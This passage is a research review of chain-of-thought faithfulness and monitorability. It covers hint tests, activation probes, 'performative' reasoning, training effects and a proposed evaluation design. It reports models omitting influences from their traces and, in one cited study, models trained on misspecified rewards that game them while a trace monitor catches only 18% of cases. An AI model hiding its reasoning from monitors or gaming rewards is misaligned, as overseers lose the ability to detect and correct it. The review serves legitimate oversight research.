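In most hint tests the hint is wrong, so following it lowers the model's score. The Redwood rerun also gave correct hints on questions the model had got wrong, where following the hint raises the score. All 30 models acknowledged correct hints less often than wrong ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. A model given a correct hint can sometimes find sound reasoning for the same answer, and sometimes it would have got the question right on a second try anyway. When *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals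 still mostly work* excluded questions the model answered correctly at least once in five attempts without the hint, the difference fell to 19 points.

An influence that a trace omits can therefore improve the answer. In this case, though, the improvement comes from the hint, which adds information to the prompt. To find out whether the reasoning also helped, an experimenter would have to keep the hint in the prompt and compare the model's accuracy with and without the trace.

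### Unfaithful reasoning with no planted hint

Arcuschin and colleagues tested models on 7,400 pairs of the reversed comparison questions described earlier, sampling ten traces for each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general bias towards yes or no on that kind of question.

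By this standard, 5.3% of pairs were unfaithful for DeepSeek-R1, 7.0% for a version of ChatGPT's GPT-4o and 19.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. R1's most common pattern was to change the facts. In other examples, models gave release dates from 1987 to 2013 for the same film, depending on which answer they were supporting.

These are mostly recall questions, on which a long trace improves accuracy little. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that, in mathematics, models sometimes correct an error without mentioning it. In one school problem, Raj has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o called the number left $y$ and wrote $y = 2 \times y$, which is true only if $y$ is zero. Two steps later it used $y = 2 \times 70 = 140$ and reached the right answer. The correct relation must have come from somewhere other than the written equation, but the error could be a slip of notation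 rather than a sign of a separate hidden solution.

On problems from the Putnam, a very hard university mathematics competition, the researchers found traces with what they call unfaithful shortcuts, where the model jumped to a correct result by clearly illogical reasoning without marking it as a guess. Shortcuts were more common than silent corrections on the Putnam problems and in reasoning models. So even if a model needs a trace to solve a hard problem, some steps in the trace may not accurately report how it reached the answer. The researchers looked for shortcuts only in steps that seemed critical to the final answer, but they judged this from the text, so a step they marked as critical may not have affected the answer.

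### Predicting the answer before the trace states it

Researchers can also look for the answer inside the model while it is still writing. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They stopped at many points in each trace and tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways:

- A probe read the activations for the text so far.
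- The researchers interrupted the trace and made the model choose an option at once.
- Another language model read the text so far and named the answer the trace had settled on, if there was one.

If the probe or the interrupted model gives the final answer well before the reader can, the text lags behind the model's internal state. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and the interrupted model often gave the final answer from the start, while the reader could do so only later. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe put over 90% on option B before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction stayed the same.

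On the harder questions in GPQA Diamond, all three methods began close to chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the reader's did. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, a drop of only about half. The measure compares rates of improvement, so a probe that stayed a constant distance ahead of the reader would also score zero.

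Reasoning can raise accuracy only on questions where the trace changes the answer. On MMLU, the trace often left R1's answer unchanged. On GPQA, R1's first answers matched its final ones little better than chance, so the trace must have changed most of them. At least in R1, then, the reasoning that can raise accuracy is mainly reasoning in which the text and the internal state change together. Smaller models trained on R1's outputs also fit this pattern. Their answers to MMLU questions were harder to predict early on, presumably because the questions were harder for them.

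Boppana and colleagues then used the probe to stop the reasoning early. On MMLU, stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. Much of the later text therefore added little accuracy, even on hard questions. The result doesn't show that the earlier text was unnecessary, because the model had already written it when the probe became confident.

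They also checked whether phrases that suggest a change of mind reflect one. R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation in 2.0% of steps when the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and in 4.5% of steps otherwise. In a question about printing part of a tuple (a fixed list) in Python 3, the probe at first favoured the Python 2 result, then switched when R1 mentioned the difference between the versions. But across all the traces, such phrases didn't reliably occur near a shift in the probe's prediction, and the pattern differed between models and between tests. The phrases may simply be more common on harder questions, where the probe is also less confident.

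### What a successful probe leaves open

If a probe can predict the answer, the activations contain information about it, but the model may not be using that information. On the "New World Order" question, the activations could indicate that B fits the facts best before the model has committed to B. Interrupting the model is a useful check because it shows what the model would answer. On MMLU, the two methods broadly agreed.

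An unsuccessful probe proves even less. Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary probes, which read one token at a time, did little better than chance on the same traces. Their probe worked because it combined information from many tokens. Someone using only ordinary probes might have concluded that the answer wasn't there.

The probe's position in the trace also matters because, as *Why2Speak* (2026) points out, activations at the end may contain information copied from the text the model has just written. Agreement between a late probe and the stated reason is therefore weak evidence that the reason existed before the model wrote it. In that study, a probe for one model's decision scored between 0.64 and 0.68 over the first three-quarters of the trace, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that saw only text scored 0.63. The probe reached 0.976 at the end of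 the trace.

The activations a study reads can also come from a different model than the one that wrote the reasoning. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses 1,016 traces by ten models that followed a misleading hint. Of these traces, 87.5% are unfaithful because they don't acknowledge the hint. The paper runs all of them through the same two small models and reads those models' activations. These activations might help a detector spot suspicious text, but they don't record how the original model reached its answer.

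In 2025 Anqi Zhang and colleagues used probes to study whether reasoning models' internal states indicate when an answer is right. Here too, a model might not use this signal and might keep writing even when its activations indicate that its answer is correct, as R1 did on MMLU.

Showing that a model uses the information requires changing it and seeing what happens to the answer. Brauer and colleagues did this for filler tokens by copying stored numbers from one question to another. Zaman and Srivastava used the logit lens on traces that never mentioned the professor and found words related to the hint in the activations, often where the model began a new numbered step. They treated this as only a rough sign of use, so they also measured the hint's indirect effect through the text.

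Circuit tracing aims to identify the model's computation by mapping how internal features (patterns of activation with an identifiable meaning) influence one another and the next token. Anthropic used it in the square-root and cosine cases described earlier, and to detect Claude working backwards from a hinted value. A probe for the final answer couldn't distinguish working backwards from a real calculation whose answer was predictable early.

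The evidence that Claude computed its stated step for the square root is stronger than the evidence that it never calculated the cosine, because a tool that captures only part of the computation can miss a calculation. These cases also involve short reasoning, whereas the traces with the largest accuracy gains can run to thousands of tokens. Boppana and colleagues note that existing interpretability methods mostly examine single tokens or layers and scale poorly to very long text.

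## Whether accuracy and faithfulness move together across models and training runs

Researchers can also compare different models, or stages in one model's training, to see whether higher accuracy comes with more faithful traces. If the accuracy gain required faithful reasoning, accuracy and faithfulness should tend to rise together. But many faithfulness scores depend on the model's answers, so a change in accuracy can affect the score even when the faithfulness of the traces hasn't changed.

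### A faithfulness score that follows accuracy

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes by counting how often each gave the same answer with a reasoning trace as without one. They treated a high rate as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. By this measure, a model with 13 billion parameters was more faithful than both the smaller and the larger models in its family.

In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the comparison with three open model families. They found a similar pattern in some, but the turning point came at about 1 billion parameters for one family and apparently below 7 billion for another.

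They also found a trivial reason for the high scores of small models. A model that can't solve a multiple-choice question may just pick its favourite letter, with or without a trace. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options, asked again without a trace, and counted how often the model picked the same letter as before:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{share of answers that are the same with and without a trace}}{\text{share of letters that stay the same after shuffling}}$$

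Four invented models show how this works on questions with four options.

| Model | Same answer with and without a trace | Same letter after shuffling | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Always guesses at random | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Knows every answer without a trace | 100% | 25% | 4 |
| Guesses without a trace, always right with one | 25% | 25% | 1 |

Unlike the original score, the corrected score distinguishes a model that always picks A from one that knows every answer. After the correction, the small models' high scores fell, and the remaining differences closely followed accuracy. A straight line through the results for each model and test accounted for 74% of the variation, up from 2.5% before the correction.

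The third row suggests why. A model that already knows the answers gives the same answer with or without a trace, and it changes the letter it picks when the options are reordered. Both behaviors raise the corrected score, so the formula itself creates some of the link with accuracy. The 74% therefore doesn't establish that accurate models reason less faithfully. The score probably measures mainly how many answers a model knows without a trace.

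The fourth row is closer to a reasoning model on hard mathematics. It has perfect accuracy, but its corrected score is no higher than that of a model that always guesses, so the link that Bentham and colleagues found needn't hold for such models. Their original score is then tied to the accuracy gain instead. Every wrong answer that a trace puts right is a changed answer, so in the earlier notation

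$$\text{share of answers that change} \ge a_T - a_0$$

If reasoning traces raise a model's accuracy from 40% to 78%, they must change at least 38% of its answers. A score that measures faithfulness by how often the trace changes the answer would therefore be at least 38%, even if every trace omitted what had influenced the model. Researchers can't use this score to test whether the accuracy gain requires faithfulness, because the gain guarantees part of the score.

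Accuracy also affects the test with reversed comparison questions. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that thinking models are generally more faithful than other models, though still sometimes unfaithful. But their test can count a pair as unfaithful only if the model is much more accurate on one question than on the other, so a model that gets everything right can't have an unfaithful pair, whatever its traces contain. Thinking models may therefore score better partly because they are more accurate.

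### What human labels add

People can label traces as faithful or unfaithful without using a formula based on answers. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi analysed 1,303 labelled traces from FaithCoT-Bench, a public collection, in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026). Four models generated the traces while answering questions about logic, algebra, common misconceptions and biology.

| Model's answer | Traces labelled faithful | Traces labelled unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
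|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Wrong | 281 | 233 | 45% |

Here, unfaithful traces are more common among wrong answers, whereas Bentham and colleagues' corrected score made accurate models look less faithful. But the labels have a weakness too, because annotators can't see a model's computations and may have been quicker to call a trace unfaithful when it ended in a wrong answer.

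Angdembay and colleagues then tested how well automatic methods could find the unfaithful traces. They measured the chance that a method ranks a random unfaithful trace above a random faithful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Flagging traces with wrong answers scored about 0.70. A score based on removing one step at a time got 0.35, worse than guessing. A language model that read the whole response did best, at 0.78.

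The step-removal score did particularly badly on right answers, at 0.33. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model which really solved the problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so its answer hardly changes and the score marks its trace as unfaithful. On wrong answers, none of the automatic scores clearly beat guessing, and the language model's result fell to 0.68.

Jia and colleagues found a similar reversal. They compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of its traces, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs did so in 54.3%. When they blocked each model from reading its trace, answer probabilities changed more for the model that acknowledged fewer hints. So in two studies that used different standards of faithfulness, a test based on removing text ranked the less faithful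 traces or models as more faithful.

### Measuring both on the same questions

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, developed a score that doesn't use the correct answer. A language model first marks which earlier steps each step logically needs. The researchers then measure how much the probability of each step depends on the steps it needs ($D_2$) and how much it depends on the rest of the earlier text ($D_1$):

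$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

Suppose a model writes "8 × 2 = 16" and then answers 16. The answer follows from that line alone. If hiding an unrelated sentence makes the model much less likely to answer 16, the model was relying on something outside its stated argument, which adds to $D_1$.

Liu and colleagues tested the score by giving a model its own earlier answer, telling it that an expert endorsed that answer, and forbidding it to mention this. The unfaithfulness of the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set of problems. The score therefore responds to a hidden influence, but only by a few points.

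They then compared the unfaithfulness scores of right and wrong answers for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct. In the table, 0 means no difference, 1 means every wrong answer scored higher than every right one, and −1 means the reverse.

| Test | Final answer | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | −0.12 | +0.19 |
| Omni-MATH-2 (harder mathematics) | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (linked facts) | +0.25 | −0.18 |

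The differences were small, and their direction changed from test to test. The other four models showed no consistent pattern. But unfaithfulness of the final answer rose with the model's uncertainty about that answer, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80.

This is better evidence than a score computed from changed answers, and it suggests that accuracy and this kind of faithfulness aren't closely linked. But the score only measures how the written steps rely on one another, and nobody compared those steps with the model's activations. The models were also chat models whose responses averaged about 600 tokens on MATH, and the results mix questions that require a trace to answer with questions that don't.

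Another way to raise accuracy is majority voting, which takes the most common answer from several traces. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, tested this with four models on 100 GSM8K problems. With five traces per problem, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 78% to 90%, while the share of traces that changed the model's immediate answer fell from 54% to 51%. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 78% to 74.3%, while that share rose from 27% to 89%.

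The Claude result is hard to believe. Each trace comes from the same model, prompt and settings however many traces the software collects, so the share for individual traces should stay about the same. A score of 74.3% is also impossible on 100 problems, so some results must be missing. A fault in collecting or reading the answers seems more likely than Mehta's explanation that Claude overthinks when it has to produce several traces, because the model writes each one separately.

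GPT-5.2's result is unsurprising. Voting can discard occasional mistakes without changing the individual traces, so the final answer can become more accurate without any change in faithfulness.

### How monitorability changes during reinforcement learning

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tracked accuracy and monitorability while training two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. They trained separate copies on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following, and mixtures of these, and based the rewards only on the answer and its format.

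They measured monitorability mostly with hint tests, using another language model to read the traces. Their score, taken from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025), multiplies the share of influenced cases that the monitor flags by the share of uninfluenced cases that it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 80% of the influenced cases and leaves alone 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

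Accuracy rose in most of the training runs, but its correlation with monitorability was weak and varied in sign by model and subject. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the correlation was positive in mathematics and often negative elsewhere. For Qwen3-4B, it was negative in mathematics and positive in programming.

Most of the improvement in monitorability came in the first 300 of 800 training steps. With mathematics training, the score rose by up to 0.11 in that period, then did not return to its early peak. The 0.11 is the difference between the best of several checkpoints and the starting model, so it probably overstates the rise. Xiong and colleagues report that Guan and colleagues also saw early gains followed by a plateau or a decline.

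The training data had a large effect on monitorability. With a mixture that left out instruction following, monitorability peaked at 0.54 for Qwen3-4B and 0.42 for the smaller model. Adding 600 steps of instruction-following training afterward raised the peaks to 0.64 and 0.57. A model's skill at following instructions didn't predict its monitorability, so the benefit seems to come from the training itself.

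In one experiment, accuracy and monitorability clearly moved in opposite directions. Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model on mathematics with different limits on response length. Longer limits gave slightly better accuracy, but the monitorability score fell from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.29 with a limit of 8,192. This is compatible with Guan and colleagues' finding that reasoning length matters for monitorability, because they varied the length when the model was answering rather than during training.

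Monitorability was also lower on harder test questions. Copying a simple hint takes no written reasoning, and a model may copy one more often when it can't solve the question. The result is therefore compatible with the argument that hard tasks force a model to write its reasoning down.

A model could also score higher just by repeating more of the prompt, which contains the hints. In the most monitorable checkpoints, the answer drew more on the prompt and less on the trace, judging by the attention between them. Xiong and colleagues therefore also changed the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed with it. In Qwen3-4B, checkpoints that did well on one test usually did well on the other. In the smaller model, this held for mathematics but not reliably for general questions.

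### What developers report and what outsiders can check

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* gives scores for five models, including two from Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, and the table shows the averages as percentages of the maximum.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
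| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

The researchers used hard questions, such as those in AIME and GPQA Diamond. They graded only the traces that led to correct answers, to avoid marking a model down for being confused by a problem it couldn't solve. The scores therefore can't be used to compare traces that led to right answers with traces that led to wrong ones.

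An argument that a model made up after settling on its answer could also score highly for coverage, and the researchers say they aren't measuring faithfulness. The grader passed some basic checks. Legibility fell to between 0% and 50% when the researchers encoded traces or rewrote them in an invented language, and coverage fell when they removed important steps. A second grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave similar results, but both graders come from the same company.

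Outside researchers can repeat the work for GPT-OSS, R1 and Qwen3, because these models are open and Google DeepMind published its grading instructions. The Gemini scores are harder to check, because they come from internal traces that users normally see only as summaries.

Sheffield and colleagues noted that the traces of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models, which is evidence against assuming that stronger models are easier to monitor. This comparison can't isolate the effect of capability, though, because OpenAI may also have changed the training and architecture between generations. Redwood Research provided an outside check by rerunning the hint test on 30 models from several developers, but it too had only summaries for the newest closed models.

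### What it costs to train for better traces

If training could make traces more faithful without lowering accuracy, that would suggest that the accuracy hadn't depended on the unfaithful parts. If accuracy fell, a developer would have to choose between accuracy and faithfulness. DeepSeek made a similar choice when it rewarded R1 for keeping its traces in one language, which made them more readable but slightly lowered accuracy. But that reward targeted readability, and a trace in mixed languages can still be faithful.

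Jia and colleagues tried to make models' answers depend more on their reasoning traces. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also strengthen ways of getting from the prompt to a correct answer without using the trace. Their most successful method, CoT Gradient, alters the training update so that only the positions of the trace tokens contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters. It leaves the model's calculations and rewards unchanged.

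The first test of CoT Gradient used arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, a small Gemma model learned to follow the hint and seldom mentioned it. CoT Gradient made the model mention the hint much more often and answer more accurately when the hint was wrong.

A second experiment is more relevant to the accuracy gain. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems without hints, using either standard reinforcement learning or CoT Gradient. The two methods produced about the same accuracy on questions without hints throughout training. When the researchers added wrong hints to the test questions, both versions of the model followed them about equally often. The traces revealed the hint less and less often as standard training went on, whereas with CoT Gradient about 90% of the traces that followed a hint reflected it in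 some way.

The two versions of the model had similar accuracy but differed in how well their traces revealed an influence on their answers. At this scale, the improvement from training didn't depend on that kind of faithfulness, and increasing it didn't measurably reduce accuracy. The experiment doesn't show whether both versions needed their traces to solve the problems, or whether the steps they wrote were the ones they used.

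Liu and colleagues also trained for faithfulness without losing accuracy, but the gains were small. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on its own correct responses.

| Training | MATH accuracy | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 17.3 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.2 | 19.8 |
| With a term that favours faithful reasoning | 78.5 | 19.7 |
| The same, with unneeded steps removed | 78.8 | 18.3 |

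Standard fine-tuning raised both accuracy and unfaithfulness by 2.5 points. The faithfulness term then lowered unfaithfulness by only 0.1 points, much less than the margin of error. Removing steps that didn't contribute to the answer lowered unfaithfulness more, but it remained higher than in the original model. Training that barely changes faithfulness provides little evidence about whether greater faithfulness reduces accuracy.

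Traces can also become misleading when the reward favours something other than the stated task. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models on tasks with deliberately wrong rewards. In one task, the models were told to stay under a word limit but were rewarded for exceeding it. In another, they were told to compare two responses fairly but were rewarded for preferring the one from Gemini. In the last, they were told to write working code but were rewarded for code that passed some tests and failed others.

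The models produced the rewarded behaviour 87% of the time on average, and a monitor reading their traces caught only 18% of these cases. On the word-limit task, the models reasoned about staying within the limit but wrote responses up to three times the limit. On the coding task, some traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

Yan and Hewitt then had a language model describe what the reward favoured, based on the responses and their rewards. They repeated the training with this description in half the prompts, but updated the model being trained as if the description had not been there. The model learned to state the real aim in its traces, and the monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%. False alarms also increased, especially on the comparison task.

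The rate of the rewarded behaviour fell slightly, from 87% to 79%. Nearly all of this fall came from GPT-OSS-120B on the word-limit task, where the rate dropped from 100% to 45%. In the other eight combinations of model and task, the average change was less than 2 points. This is a small loss of reward, but models earn high reward here by failing at the stated task, so it is weak evidence about any loss of accuracy. Writing too much or favouring Gemini also takes no long calculation, so a model can do either without working it out in a trace.

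Yan and Hewitt also tested how traces affect answers by giving traces from the trained models to the original model and letting it write the response. On the word-limit task, traces from both kinds of training made the original model exceed the limit at nearly the same rate. The aim of exceeding the limit was explicit in some traces, while others only listed a great many topics to cover. A trace can therefore lead to the rewarded result even when a reader can't tell from it what the model is doing.

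### An evaluation that could separate accuracy from faithfulness

A better evaluation would measure the accuracy gain and faithfulness separately, on questions where the trace makes a difference. It could work as follows:

1. Choose one open reasoning model and a set of questions with checkable answers. Keep the model's parameters fixed and sample many responses to each question, because a single change of answer could be chance.
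2. Measure accuracy with no trace, with filler as long as the usual trace, with the real trace, and with an altered trace. In the no-trace condition, leave the model no room to reason in its visible answer. For the altered trace, change several linked steps at once and make the model answer immediately, so that it can't use a spare copy of a result or work it out again. Rewording the trace without changing its meaning would control for the effect of unfamiliar text.
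3. Use half of the responses to find the questions that the model solves only with its real trace. Use the other half for the remaining measurements, because some questions will land in this group by luck.
4. Measure faithfulness without looking at whether the answer is right. On problems with known intermediate values, the experimenter can look for those values in the activations and change them to see whether the model uses them. A planted influence would test for omissions.
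5. Compare faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question, so that differences in difficulty don't affect the result.

Suppose accuracy on the questions that need a trace is 10% with filler and 80% with faithful traces. If unfaithful traces give 75%, most of the gain doesn't require faithfulness. If they give 15%, nearly all of the gain comes with faithful traces. That wouldn't prove that faithfulness causes the gain, because a lapse in reasoning could make a trace both unfaithful and wrong. A stronger test would be to train two versions of the model to differ in faithfulness and compare their accuracy.

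The table shows which parts of this design some of the published studies include.

| Study | Accuracy without a trace | Filler | Altered trace | Separate measure of faithfulness | Questions split by need for a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| He and colleagues | yes | yes | replaced text | no | yes, by design |
| METR's clue experiment | yes | no | no | whether the trace reveals the clue | yes |
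| Bentham and colleagues | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Angdembay and colleagues | no | no | steps removed | human labels | no, by correctness |
| Liu and colleagues | no | no | steps removed | yes | no |
| Xiong and colleagues | no | no | changed conclusion | hint tests | no, by difficulty |
| Jia and colleagues | no | no | changed hint | hint tests | no |

None of these studies has every part. He et al. come closest on the accuracy conditions, but used an artificial card problem and didn't measure faithfulness. METR tested cases where the model needed its trace, but checked only whether the trace revealed that the model had used a clue.

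The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B that Jia and colleagues trained would be a practical starting point, because they have similar accuracy but differ in how often their traces reveal a hint. Testing each version with no trace and with filler would identify the problems it solves only by reasoning. If the version that reveals hints less often gained just as much on those problems, its gain couldn't have depended on a tendency to reveal hints.
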